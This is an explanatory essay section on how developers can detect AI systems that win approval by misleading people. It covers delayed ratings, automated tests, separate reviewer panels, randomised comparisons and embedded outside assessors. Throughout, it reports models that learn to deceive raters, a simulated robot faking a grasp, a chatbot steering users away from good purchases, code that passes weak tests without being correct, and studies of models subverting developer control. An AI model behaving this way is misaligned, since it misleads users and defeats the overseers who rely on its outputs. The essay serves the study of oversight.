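The researchers tested both assistants with 200 people. Each participant looked for a product with a required feature, rated the assistant, and rated it again after learning whether anything they had bought was suitable. The benefit score below is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with the cheapest scoring 1.

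| Assistant trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Later rating | Benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Their later ratings differed clearly.

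Delaying the rating works when the person learns the truth and still cares about the same thing. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing more, so the second rating could not reveal that an assistant had talked someone out of a good purchase, as the simulated booking chatbot learned to do. A later rating would not help Alice either, because by then she is content. The participants also chose from a few set questions and received prewritten answers, and it is much easier to check a television's resolution than to determine whether a career or a divorce was a good idea.

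### Tests that do not depend on persuasion

Programs that run tests or check proofs can detect any fault that someone has specified exactly, and a confident tone does not affect their results. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, accuracy improved, and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

Tests miss whatever they don't cover, and an incomplete test can create the gap it was meant to close. The reward for the programs was itself an automated test, and it failed because it covered only two easy cases. One program from the trained model passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of the full set. Many questions people ask a chatbot, such as how to answer an angry friend, have no full set of tests.

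Developers can also give people better information. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot by judging videos of it. They saw the robot from a single angle, and it learned to look as if it were grasping an object when it was not. The researchers already knew what the raters could not see, so they could easily fix this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

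### Reviewers kept apart from training

Another safeguard is a panel of reviewers whose ratings developers never use for training. Such a panel can reveal when a model has learned the quirks of one reward model, as Meta's trials with real users did.

A separate panel cannot detect an error that convinces people in general. The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' experiment were separate in this sense because none of their ratings entered training, but the trained models still misled them. The reward models and the simple tests shared the reviewers' weaknesses, so errors that got past them also got past the reviewers. A panel adds more if its members have what ordinary raters lack, such as the source documents, expert knowledge or several hours to review.

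The separation also fails if developers use the panel to choose between models. If they release whichever of ten equally accurate versions the panel likes best, they will tend to release the most convincing one. Consequence-blind training therefore excludes such selection. Letting the panel veto a version is less risky than letting it rank several, but if developers respond to each veto by trying again, they are still selecting for the panel's approval.

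### Comparing people with and without the system

None of these checks measures a change in the people themselves, which requires knowing what would have happened without the system. Carroll and his co-authors define influence this way, as the difference between how someone's preferences develop with the AI and how they would have developed without it. In the hospital example, a comparison with similar hospitals that had not adopted the model would show that 50% of group B survived there, instead of 30%, regardless of the model's accuracy.

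A randomised comparison can detect harm even when users are satisfied and predictions are accurate, provided that researchers measure the right outcome. For instance, they would have to measure Alice's diet to find that it had become worse, because a survey of her satisfaction would suggest that the change was a success. Researchers cannot use such a comparison to determine whether a change in someone's values is an improvement.

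Like the feed experiments, the comparison misses effects that reach both groups. People who never use a chatbot still read its text and talk to its users, and within a few years researchers may be unable to find a comparison group that hasn't been exposed to chatbots. Researchers can partly compensate by introducing new features in some regions before others and by recording people's views and habits beforehand. To measure slow effects, a company would have to withhold a popular product from some people for years.

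### Outside assessors

Most of these checks depend on information that only the developer has. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside their companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, received access similar to an employee's and will publish its results. Anthropic says it gave this access because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, since some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

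OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control of them or their successors, including whether training creates an incentive to do so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (raising a score without doing the task as intended).

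These assessors can investigate how a company trained a model and chose between versions. The field studies of recommender systems could not investigate this, and tests of the finished product seldom reveal it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. An assessor inside OpenAI in April 2025 might have asked why the release checks for GPT-4o included no test for sycophancy.

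Even when assessors get access, the public may not learn what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns a different subject, how much AI speeds up the company's research, but it shows a general limit. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that, so readers at least know how much they must take on trust. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that access in OpenAI's pilot seems much more restricted than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) itself warns that such programmes may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if companies give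 their findings little weight.

Assessors can be misled by a model's output like anyone else who reads it. Unlike ordinary reviewers, they can compare the output with training records and internal test results. But to find out whether a chatbot has changed its users, they would need data on those users over months or years, ideally with a comparison group. A six-week review of a company's tests could establish whether the company collects such data.

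### The case that oversight remains workable

The approval example gives a reason for optimism. As long as reviewers prefer right answers to wrong ones, training rewards accuracy wherever the model can achieve it. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing passages, the same kind of training made the model much more accurate. They accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but their result suggests that better information can make honesty the easier way to a high score. More capable models may also have less need to persuade reviewers because they know more of the answers, though their remaining mistakes will be on questions that are hard for reviewers too.

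Overseers also need to check only a sample of the answers. Suppose experts with enough time and all the sources examine 200 approved answers from each version in the approval example. On average, they would find about 17 wrong answers before training and 35 after it, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. A few hundred careful checks can therefore reveal a problem that people miss in thousands of quick ratings. This works only for questions whose answers experts can eventually establish.

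Developers can also test the reviewers. If they slip last year's wrong answers into this year's reviews and more of them pass than did last year, the reviewers have changed. If those answers fail as often as before but new wrong answers pass more often, the model has become more convincing. The two problems need different remedies, and developers can't tell which one they have from the overall approval rate alone.

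AI can help people check AI output. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people checking facts in AI-written answers. Using the AI's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with people's gave better results than using either alone. An AI assistant further improved people's accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence.

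Other attempts have been less successful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which confidence was low and human judgement was therefore most needed. Showing people a model's suggestions raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking the work of AI agents. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. An oversight team that measured its success by speed and confidence would have adopted the display on the mistaken belief that it improved those judgements.

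Several imperfect checks can work well together if they miss different errors. If reviewers miss 45% of 300 wrong answers and a separate test misses 30% of those, about 40 get past both. More would get through if the test tends to miss the same answers as the reviewers, and training a model to pass both checks would favour those answers. Developers therefore need to keep some checks out of training and out of routine decisions about which version to release.

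Changing preferences are the most difficult case, because there may be no right answer for an expert to find. Carroll and his co-authors are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends, patients and students in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of a person's preferences should take priority, and AI systems might learn to make similar compromises. The evidence on covert persuasion also suggests that most opinions do not change quickly in everyday use. But a teacher or a doctor influences a limited number of people, and colleagues, relatives and former students can all object. A chatbot has private conversations with hundreds of millions of people, so overseers would have to seek out some of those outside views deliberately, for example by asking people, before they start using it, what kinds of influence they would welcome.
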